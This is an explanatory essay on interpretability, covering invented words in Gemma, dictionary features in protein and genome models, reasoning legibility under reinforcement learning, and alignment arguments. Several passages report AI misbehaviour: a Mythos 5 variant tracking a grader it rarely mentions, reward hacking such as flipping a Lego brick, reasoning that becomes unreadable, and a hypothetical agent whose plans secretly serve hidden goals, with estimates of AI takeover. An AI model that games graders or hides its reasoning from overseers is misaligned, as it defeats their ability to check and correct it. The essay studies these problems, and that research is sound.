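A language model turns each input token into a vector, called an embedding. To create a word, the researchers add a token with a new embedding, put the token in prompts, and train only that embedding so that the model favours one set of answers over another. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

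Researchers first taught human concepts to Gemma, an open model from Google. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always says 5 or 7. It has only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number in 100 guesses, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance in 10. Teaching Gemma a new word for diverse answers greatly improved its odds.

To learn a concept from Gemma, the team had it rate its own answers, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this new sense, Gemma produced answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The results also showed a little about which kinds of answers Gemma rates highly. A high-scoring recipe was effusive, while Gemma refused the request for a bad one, and it often rates refusals lowest.

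### A "lack" answer

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model with 4 billion weights. They trained seven words, each on 2,100 examples, and tried them on 100 new questions. They also asked Gemma what each word meant. Since a model can make up a definition, they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's description or synonym and checked whether this changed the answers in the same way.

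The scores show how much of the gap each version closed:

(result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2, so an average of 2 sentences would score 98%.

| Intended effect on answers | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
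| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words work well, except for long answers. The descriptions are also impressive, because Gemma never trained on a definition of any of the words, but it had help from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma answered a dozen questions about each word, and Gemini turned the replies into an instruction. Gemini could sometimes have inferred the meaning from the style of Gemma's replies, as the researchers suspect happened with "like".

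In an early, informal trial, Gemma generated "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. When the team asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently but strike people as unrelated. Another odd suggestion, "record", had no effect, so a strange request is not enough by itself to shorten answers.

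It is less clear how alien these synonyms are. The researchers judged that "lack" has little to do with brevity, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should be meagre. Many of the other synonyms may partly reflect where the word's embedding started rather than what it learned in training. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it include "exact" and "precise". The word for using "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms include "solitary" and "lone". This can't explain "lack", because the word for one-sentence answers also started as a copy of "accurate".

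The team also trained a word to mean answers that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept with no everyday name. When requests included this word, Gemma's answers met the standard 67% of the time, compared with 28% when Gemma saw five examples instead. However, answers to requests with a word trained in the same experiment to mean short answers met it 72% of the time. Much of what the first word conveyed may therefore have been brevity. When the researchers asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and the share that met the probability standard dropped to 24%.

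More recently, the method has been used to train models rather than explain them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a frozen model a word for an unwanted trait, using many forms of question, and then uses the word alone as the system prompt during further training. The word is removed before the model is released, in the hope that the trait will stay tied to the word and disappear with it.

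### Unfamiliar or indescribable

A feature for Texas represents a familiar concept that already has a name. The helix and the character-count curve are unfamiliar, but people can learn them and show their understanding by predicting a model's behavior. For example, someone who understands the curve can predict what Haiku will do when a researcher moves its activations to another point. People can't yet do this in general with the new words. They can use one to control a model without being able to say what it means.

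Nobody has yet worked out what other representation models use besides the helix when they divide or multiply, or what representation links "lack" to short answers in two different models. Both may turn out to be simple, as the curve did after the first probes failed.

Addition and line-breaking involve quantities that researchers could calculate in advance, so they could match a model's activations to the numbers 1 to 150 and look at the shape they formed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult for concepts that nobody can put on a scale.

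## Protein and genome models, trained on neither human text nor self-play

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Particular stretches of the chain have particular jobs. A binding site, for instance, holds on to another molecule. An organism's DNA sets the order of the amino acids. DNA is a much longer chain, built from four kinds of unit called bases. A gene is typically a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein, and a genome is all the DNA of an organism.

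Biologists write proteins and genomes as strings of letters, so a model can train on them as a language model trains on text, by predicting a hidden letter or the next one. Evolution makes these strings partly predictable. Mutations keep changing them, but organisms with a broken protein tend to die out. Nearly every species may have the same amino acid at a position that a binding site depends on, while other positions vary freely. A model that can recognise binding sites will therefore predict the letters better, even though its training data contains no sentences about binding sites.

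### Matching features to a protein database

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse dictionaries on a small version of ESM-2, a model that predicts hidden amino acids. Each of the model's six layers produces 320 activations per amino acid, which a dictionary re-expresses using 10,240 features. To see which features match known biology, Simon and Zou compared them with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that marks binding sites, structural motifs and other regions on proteins.

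As in the rule checks on Leela's features, a match depends on precision and recall. Simon and Zou counted precision by amino acid but recall by region, so a feature finds a region if it is active there at least once. They did this because many features are narrower than the annotations. One feature responds to just two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Counted by amino acid, its recall is 1.1%, but it finds every such region in the test set. The two numbers combine into

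F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active on 50 amino acids, 40 of them inside a certain kind of binding site, and is active in 12 of the 20 such sites. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.69. A match required an F1 above 0.5, both on the proteins used to find the match and on 25,000 others.

| | Units per layer | Matching units in the best layer | Concepts matched |
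|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Dictionary features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Dictionary features, shuffled network | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled network is ESM-2 with the values inside each set of weights randomly rearranged. Its dictionaries had as many chances as the trained network's to match a region in the database by luck. None of their features did, although hundreds responded to a single kind of amino acid. This test separates trained from untrained networks much more clearly than the usual readability scores do for language models. Matching specific regions in a database is a stricter test than having a judge look for any plausible description.

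The counts of 2,548 and 46 exaggerate the dictionary's advantage over neurons, because a dictionary has 32 times as many units. As a share of the units, the figures are 25% and 14%. The test also counted a neuron as active only when its value was high, so it would have missed a neuron that signals a concept with strongly negative values, as Cammarata thinks many neurons in language models do. The number of different concepts, 143 against 15, is better evidence that the dictionary helps.

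A feature can also be more specific than the database label it matches. Three features near the binding site of kinases, a family of enzymes, respond to different parts of that site, but the database label does not distinguish between them.

Simon and Zou used steering to check whether a few features affect ESM-2's predictions. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine. When Simon and Zou strengthened features for this pattern at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. The test covers one simple pattern in a handful of short sequences, and Simon and Zou say that steering more complex biological concepts remains difficult.

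### Viral DNA in Evo 2

Evo 2 is roughly a genome counterpart to ESM-2, but it predicts the next base in a sequence rather than a hidden part of the sequence. It was trained on 9 trillion bases from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model represents several things biologists recognise, including the boundaries of the coding parts of genes, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

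In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire trained dictionaries on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, whose features looked the most biologically interesting at first inspection. Goodfire also scored features with Simon and Zou's version of F1, but it doesn't report the number of matches or a comparison with neurons, so we can't say whether Evo 2 is more or less legible than ESM-2.

The Evo 2 team looked for a prophage feature by comparing each feature's activity inside and outside known prophages, then choosing the one with the largest difference. Such a search always returns a feature, even if none represents prophages, so the later tests of this feature matter more than how the team found it.

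One test involved CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that stores fragments of viral DNA between copies of a repeated sequence. The prophage feature was active on the fragments, and it stayed active when the researchers scrambled them. The pattern disappeared when they replaced the repeats with a series of unrelated sequences. When they instead replaced every repeat with the same scrambled sequence, the feature lost its activity on only the first two fragments. Here the feature seems to respond to being between repeats, where viral DNA is usually found, rather than to the viral DNA itself. "Prophage" is a reasonable name for it, but would lead people to expect that scrambling the viral DNA would make the feature inactive.

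In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature's score is impressive given that nobody trained it to find viruses, but the concept the feature represents only partly overlaps with the biologists' concept.

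The team also tested features for the coding and non-coding parts of genes, found in human DNA, on the woolly mammoth genome. The features still marked the parts of a gene correctly, even though Evo 2 had not trained on mammoth DNA. It had trained on the African elephant's genome, however, so the mammoth's was not entirely unlike its training data.

### A label missing from the database

When a feature is active where the database has no label, either the feature or the database may be wrong. Simon and Zou found a feature that responds to one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The unlabelled protein closely resembled the others around the active position. They then looked it up in InterPro, another protein database, and found a reference to a Nudix motif.

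The feature therefore exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot but revealed nothing new to biology, since another database already had the information. The InterPro entry confirms only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein, though the similarity to labelled examples makes the position convincing. A second feature led the researchers to a missing label for a larger region in another protein, which they confirmed in the same way.

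The most interesting proposal came from a feature that, unlike these two, matched no known concept. Simon and Zou examined the proteins that activated it and a description by Claude, and concluded that it responds near the places where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar-carrying molecule. One of these enzymes had annotated binding sites beside the positions where the feature was active, and they used these to propose sites in similar enzymes that had no such annotations. This would be new information, but they did not test the proposal and say that it needs further validation.

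### Human concepts without human prose

Protein and genome models are not trained on human text, so their concepts cannot come from it. This extends the AlphaZero result, because people designed the rules of chess but did not design how proteins fold. Finding a concept of binding sites in ESM-2 is therefore better evidence for the domain-structure hypothesis than finding a concept of checkmate in AlphaZero.

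People still influence these models by choosing the training data. The Evo 2 team focused much of the training on regions around genes because they had found that this improved several predictions about mutations. They also left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for causing harm, and Evo 2 performs poorly on those viruses, as intended. These choices affect which concepts a model can learn without supplying the concepts.

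A subtler difficulty is that biologists' annotations and protein models often draw on much the same evidence. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that biologists often find a motif by lining up protein regions that share a function and looking for what the sequences have in common. A protein model also learns what related sequences have in common, so it would be surprising if it had not found some of the same patterns. Simon and Zou cite research suggesting that protein models mainly store patterns of this kind rather than the physics of folding. A feature for a binding site may therefore respond to the usual sequence of such a site without representing how molecules bind.

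Some human categories depend on more than similar sequences. Biochemists sort enzymes into seven broad classes by the kind of reaction they speed up, and each class has many subclasses. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether features from ESMC, a newer protein model, carry information about these classes. They withheld one subclass at a time, trained a simple classifier on the others, and used it to predict the broad class of the withheld enzymes. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used only the runs of three amino acids in each protein. The features evidently carry some information about chemistry that extends to unfamiliar enzymes. But the classifier learned the seven classes from human labels, so its accuracy, like a probe's, shows what people can read from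 the model.

Biological sequences are also extremely varied, so the results fit the data-variety explanation as well as the domain-structure hypothesis. They leave open whether human prose makes a difference, because nobody has scored a text model and a protein model against equally complete lists of concepts.

### Features that match nothing known

Even in the best layer, three quarters of ESM-2's features match no Swiss-Prot concept, and Simon and Zou report that less than 20% of features across layers could be labelled. Some of the unmatched features respond to a single kind of amino acid, which is easy to understand but isn't on the Swiss-Prot list. Others represent known biology that the list leaves out, such as the feature for sugar-handling enzymes and one that responds to a spiral structure. Lists of known concepts are also short. For example, the main database of short motifs in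 complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to the MotifAE study.

To look beyond the database labels, Simon and Zou had Claude describe 1,200 random features, then predict how strongly new proteins would activate each one. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. This suggests that many unmatched features respond to something consistent. However, Claude also received each protein's name, family and known functions, and only had to predict the highest activation in the protein. It could therefore predict accurately from the protein's family without identifying what the feature detects within the protein. The test also excluded features that too few proteins strongly activated, which might include both noise and rare discoveries.

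More recent projects label every feature. The research organisation Biohub released ESMC, a model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, in May 2026. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* (2026) reports that AI agents described each of the model's roughly 16,000 features by relating it to known biology in protein databases. According to Hu and colleagues, the largest categories are structural motifs, with 3,096 features, and binding sites, such as those for small molecules, with 2,984. But if the agents write a description for every feature, the number of descriptions doesn't show how many features match no known biology. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, points out that the usual test of a description measures both the clarity of the feature and the language model's skill at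 describing it. A perfectly regular feature can therefore score badly if the language model doesn't know the biology.

One way around this is to test whether a feature is consistent before looking for a name for it. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) checks features against more than 20 sources of annotations and also aligns the local structures of proteins around where a feature is active. If very different proteins have the same shape there, the feature probably tracks something real, whether or not biologists have a word for it.

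In Lindsey and colleagues' study, various genome models, not just Evo 2, flagged 305 regions as possible prophages that were missing from the reference list. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak signs of a virus or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. These were regions of DNA rather than features, but unmatched features seem likely to include the same mixture of a few real discoveries, many ambiguous cases and some errors.

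Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, features associated with heat-resistant nanobodies (small antibody fragments) pointed both to amino acids already known to stabilise them and to others that nobody had characterised. Testing such hypotheses takes experiments. For example, biologists could replace the uncharacterised amino acids one at a time and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

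## Reinforcement learning applied to language models

Current language models go through two main kinds of training, whereas AlphaZero and the protein models each went through one. Language models are trained first on human text and then with reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, for example, doesn't favour reasoning that people can follow, so reinforcement learning could remove some of the legibility that training on human text produced.

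So far, there is better evidence of this in what models write than in their activations. People often confuse the two. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Even when this text is readable, it may not describe what happens in the activations. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was clear but wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell cautions that a chain of thought "isn't necessarily faithful to what's going on" inside the model. A network whose features are easy to interpret could also produce unreadable text.

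### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of its model Claude Mythos 5, describes how the model's reasoning changed during reinforcement learning. Anthropic had other Claude models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from this training. In a few kinds of task, long stretches of reasoning filled with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to more normal language just before it used a tool or addressed a person.

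The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most attempts with long reasoning began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic gives no exact rate for this puzzle or the other tasks.

A reader can still work out parts of the published excerpt. It seems that curly brackets enclose the cards in a few storage spaces, an arrow from the jack of hearts to the queen of spades is a move, and skulls mark dead ends. Someone who studied enough of these transcripts might learn to read much more of them. If so, the text would be unfamiliar rather than meaningless, like the helix that some models use for numbers, but it would still be useless to a person who had to check it quickly.

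The change is milder outside training. Anthropic ran about 2,900 test sessions on each of several models, and another AI model scored the results. Mythos 5's reasoning was clearly less legible than that of the three earlier Claude models, mostly because it was dense and full of jargon. But these models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning. The card puzzle is better evidence about the cause because the change there happened within one training run.

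DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, once looked like a more dramatic example. For the paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a researcher who writes as Jozdien had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning for illegibility, and the paper reported that 29.4% of the samples scored 7 or more. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same test through Novita, a different company that hosts the model. These are the results, with the figures for the first host, Targon, recalculated from Jozdien's data:

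| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Samples scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

If reinforcement learning had made R1's reasoning illegible, the gibberish should have appeared on both hosts. The first host's version also gave more wrong answers, especially where its reasoning was illegible, so that company was probably running the model incorrectly. Jozdien found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results. Jozdien also reported feedback that GPT-4o had given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was only hard to follow.

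*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. Across 85,000 chains of thought from 12 models, those from the best-performing models were among the least useful. This fits the idea that stronger reasoning is harder to follow, but the study doesn't compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A weak model may also fail to follow an argument that is clearly written but difficult.

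### Drift, leftovers or shorthand

Drift is one of several possible reasons why a model's reasoning becomes strange. The wording moves away from ordinary English because training doesn't reward the model for keeping to it. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about chains of thought, one participant favours this explanation for OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The participant doubts that such phrases are an efficient code, since repeating a word would be of little use in one.

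The strange text could also be a leftover habit, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did in its successful attempts, including steps that contributed nothing. A third possibility is shorthand, like hurried private notes that only their writer can read. The card-puzzle excerpt looks more like shorthand because it seems to record where the cards are, while o3's phrase looks more like drift or a leftover habit.

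Editing the reasoning text could help separate these explanations. If a strange passage is only a leftover, a model should do just as well without it. If it is shorthand, deleting it should make the answers worse, but replacing it with a full explanation in plain English should not. The Targon results don't settle the question for R1. Its illegible reasoning often accompanied wrong answers, but, as Jozdien points out, such reasoning could be worse than plain English and still better than none.

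### Old features and new ones

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, studied what reinforcement learning does to activations by training two copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a teacher model's worked solutions. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward based on the final answer. The team did this with two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B.

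They compared each trained copy with the original using a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that rewrites the activations of two models at once with a shared list of features. Each feature has a separate direction in each model, and the sizes of these directions show how much the feature contributes to each. The team calculated

score = (size after training) / (size before training + size after training)

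where the size is the sum of the direction's entries, ignoring signs. A feature with size 1 before training and 3 afterwards scores 3/4, or 0.75. A feature that contributes equally to both models scores 0.5, a completely new one scores 1, and one that training eliminated scores 0.

Most features scored about 0.5 after both kinds of training, but imitation produced many features above 0.8 and eliminated a noticeable number of old ones. Reinforcement learning produced very few features near either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models together showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment on a Llama model.

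The copy trained by reinforcement learning kept its old features even though it improved more than the copy trained by imitation. Qwen3-4B originally solved 26.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after imitation and 77.0% after reinforcement learning. On a science quiz that neither copy had trained for, reinforcement learning raised the score from 78.5% to 89.5%, while imitation lowered it to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning also added fewer new features than imitation did, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards tended to replace a model's human concepts with alien ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that it added fewer because imitation specifies every step of the reasoning, whereas a reward for the final answer can strengthen whatever useful steps the model already takes.

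This is the most direct evidence that the second stage of training mostly reuses what the first produced, but it has limits. The scores measure whether features are shared, not whether people can interpret them. A feature can also have the same size in both models but do a different job in each, and familiar features can combine into a calculation that nobody understands. The models are small, and the team compared versions saved during only a single pass through the training problems. Leading developers train much larger models this way for far longer.

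Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 most distinctive features at five points in training. With imitation, many features stayed on the list throughout. With reinforcement learning, the list changed almost completely from one point to the next until near the end. They interpret this as continual reorganisation, but they trained a separate crosscoder for each point and warn that features from separate crosscoders aren't directly comparable. When few features are distinctive, small errors can also change which ones make the top 50.

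### Switching the features off and on

Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help a model with tasks outside its mathematics training. From five general tests, they selected the questions that the original model got wrong and the rewarded copy got right. They looked for features that were more active in the rewarded copy on all five tests, and found 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off in the rewarded copies made 14–46% of the answers to the selected questions wrong. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 13–56% of the answers.

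The team concludes that the original models already had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. That would fit well with reuse, but the choice of questions exaggerates the effect. The original models had got all of the selected questions wrong and the rewarded copies had got them all right, so the originals could only improve and the copies could only get worse. The tests are also multiple choice, and when a model is wrong on a question with four options, switching to another option at random corrects it a third of the time. A strong push in any direction might therefore correct many answers, and most of the reported gains are below a third or not far above it. Pushing equally hard on random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features the team chose.

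### A concept that the text leaves out

In a version of Mythos 5 that differs from the released model, Anthropic found that reinforcement learning strengthened the concept that a person or a model would grade the work. Researchers could read this concept in the activations but almost never in the text.

The researchers took the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript of a coding task and used a natural language autoencoder to describe them in sentences. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader that the visible text didn't mention. In tasks where a model could raise its reward by exploiting the grader, this awareness became more common as training progressed. Most of these descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed, but some described the model as considering how to satisfy one.

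Natural language autoencoders often make false claims, so Anthropic checked the results with probes. The team calculated the difference in activations between paired English sentences, such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version adding that the code will be graded. Transcripts where the autoencoder had detected grader awareness matched these differences more closely. Steering the model away from them lowered the reward and made the model less likely to announce that it was following the user's instructions or to flag minor decisions as judgement calls. The steering mainly changed how the model presented its work rather than the solutions themselves.

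The steering result is good evidence for reuse, because the directions came from the model's response to ordinary sentences about grading. A habit encouraged by reinforcement learning therefore depended at least partly on a concept that people have and can put into words. The result also shows why reading a model's text is a poor substitute for interpreting its activations, since a person could have understood every word of these transcripts without learning that the model was taking a grader into account.

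Grader awareness became more common during training, but Anthropic's sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for finding it, did not reveal it. The researchers suspect that the autoencoders' dictionaries lacked the right features or that their own way of interpreting features was inadequate.

### Following training on Diplomacy

A dictionary made for one model can also help researchers study text from another. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. Yan, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play it. The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained, with smaller rewards such as 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases.

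The team saved Qwen's messages, reasoning and other actions and fed this text to Gemma 3, a different model for which dictionaries already existed. They looked for Gemma features whose activity rose or fell over Qwen's training, and had a language model group similar features. The resulting descriptions were often easy to understand. As training progressed, Qwen more often took on the persona of Napoleon and used royal titles. It also sent more duplicate messages, which earned rewards, and wrote more duplicate diary entries, which did not. The team confirmed both kinds of duplication by searching for repeated text.

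The usefulness of the descriptions is less clear. When the team gave a language model two excerpts and asked which came later in training, 26 of 29 grouped descriptions significantly improved its accuracy. People did better with 7 of the 12 descriptions tested on them and considerably worse with one. In another test, an untrained model scored 14.2% higher after the team added ten of the descriptions to its instructions. If the gain is real, at least some of what Qwen learned can be passed on in words. However, Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006, which fits 20 games with the descriptions and 20 without. They describe only ten of each, which would give a p-value of about 0.05.

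These features belong to Gemma, so they show how Gemma represents Qwen's text. The team never examined Qwen's own activations. If training had given Qwen an unfamiliar way of assessing the board, these dictionaries could detect it only through its effect on the text. For example, if Qwen had come to use the word "alliance" mainly when it was about to attack, Gemma's feature for alliances would still be active, but its label would be misleading.

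The dictionaries were made before the training, so their features reflect the text that Gemma had processed rather than anything Qwen learned from the game. They can be used to track familiar things that become more common, such as imperial titles, but there is no reason to expect them to include a feature for a new strategy. Dividing the text into passages of 1,024 tokens also makes it easy to miss plans that develop over a whole game. A crosscoder trained on Qwen's activations before and after the games would be a better way to look for new features.

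### Self-play with a head start

The reinforcement learning in these studies still used tasks that people had designed. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed human examples from this stage. Their system, Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a language model that invents programming problems and then solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. The model works out the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

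The model also earns a reward for inventing useful problems. It attempts each new problem several times, and the reward is

1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

unless all or none of the attempts succeed, in which case it is 0. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The researchers wanted problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest ones that the model can still occasionally solve.

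Absolute Zero Reasoner did better on average at mathematics and coding than similar models that had trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. This resembles AlphaZero's success without human games, a comparison Zhao and colleagues also make. But unlike AlphaZero, Absolute Zero Reasoner had already trained on human text and code, and its problems are in Python, a language that people designed.

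This head start affects what self-play can achieve. One starting model, which had extra training on code, was 3.6 points worse at mathematics than its general-purpose counterpart before self-play but 0.7 points better after the same self-play. The trained system also often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in its programs, a human habit it could have picked up from its earlier training. When the starting point was a Llama model, the reasoning was occasionally alarming, and the researchers called this an "uh-oh moment". They could notice the problem because the text was still readable.

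### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI to rely much less on human data. In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that the most useful human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world.

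Silver and Sutton also question whether AI should reason as people do. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. It would have had to make predictions and test them to discover that this was wrong. They expect that agents could find better ways of thinking than human language, and acknowledge that this may make the agents harder to interpret.

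Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this loss of legibility doesn't happen quickly, at least in small models that start from human text. The card puzzle suggests that it could happen later, since Mythos 5's reasoning became unreadable only near the end of training. But that evidence is about text, and a model can change how it writes without changing its underlying concepts much.

Zhao and colleagues mainly report Absolute Zero Reasoner's scores and written reasoning, not its activations, so their findings don't show whether self-play gave it new concepts. Because it starts from open models, other researchers could use a crosscoder to compare its features before and after training. Repeating the comparison after much longer self-play, and testing whether people can interpret the new features, would show how long the legibility it gained from human text lasts.

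## What legible concepts would mean for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers state those aims in human concepts and use the same concepts to check for problems. If a system has no concept of honesty, telling it to be honest will achieve little, and researchers won't find a concept of lying in its activations.

### The case that language models were good news

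Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in a December 2022 post that AI was developing in a direction that made alignment easier. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces part of the post. A few years earlier, Leike wrote, the most likely route to human-level AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in many different games. Such agents would have learned to maximise simple scores for things like winning or surviving, and would have known little about human values.

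Language models start with a lot of information about people, and developers can communicate with them in words. Written principles can guide a model only if it understands terms like "helpful" and "harmless", as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop the argument in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They begin with rewards that failed to capture what people wanted. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In a boat race, an agent that earned points for hitting targets went round in circles hitting the same ones. Even a sensible reward can leave the aim ambiguous. One agent learned to open chests with keys in levels with many chests and few keys. When it moved to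 levels with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as a goal too.

A developer can ask a language model to put the red brick on top of the blue one, or explain that keys matter only for opening chests. This works because the model's idea of "on top of" is close enough to the developer's, and training on human text helps make it so.

### Plans that anyone can read

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on language agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and keep their goals, beliefs and plans in text files. In Smallville, a simulated town, each character's program records what the character observes, and a language model uses the important memories to plan the next day. One character, Sam Moore, woke up wanting to run in a local election and spent the day persuading other residents to vote for him. Anyone who opened his file could read his goal and plans.

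This argument does not depend on readable activations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may do little to help us understand the network itself. They compare this to understanding people, whose actions we explain by their beliefs and desires without examining their neurons.

They illustrate the possible benefit with an estimate from 2021 by Carlsmith, which multiplies four probabilities:

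0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Assuming that people build artificial general intelligence, these are the probabilities that systems which don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do, that some systems meet situations in which they seek power, that they go on to disempower humanity permanently, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents might divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second:

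0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

The third number falls because people, or weaker AI systems, could read an agent's plans and stop it in time. If reading the plans gave no protection, that number would go back to 0.4 and the total would be about 0.5%, ten times as high. A more cautious version of the calculation gives 1.9%.

One worry is that the underlying model might have goals of its own and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model it is controlling an agent. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

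That was a fair picture of language agents in 2023. Since then, developers have used a lot of reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents, and a version of Mythos 5 took account of a grader that it almost never mentioned in its text. A model could also pursue a hidden aim without storing a plan if its fixed weights produced the same aim at every call. Written plans are still worth reading, but we need another way to check whether they are honest. Activations could provide one if they stay readable as systems improve.

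### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One reason to think they might is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing but keeps what matters for predicting its effects elsewhere. For example, an astronomer can work out a planet's path by treating its star as a single point with a mass. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post, divides the idea into three claims: the physical world allows such summaries, people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and a wide variety of minds will converge on them. The hypothesis is related to the domain-structure hypothesis but broader.

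Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has a concept that explains everything the parts have in common. Alice can be certain that Bob's concept determines hers, whatever his concept is, exactly when hers, Λ, meets two conditions:

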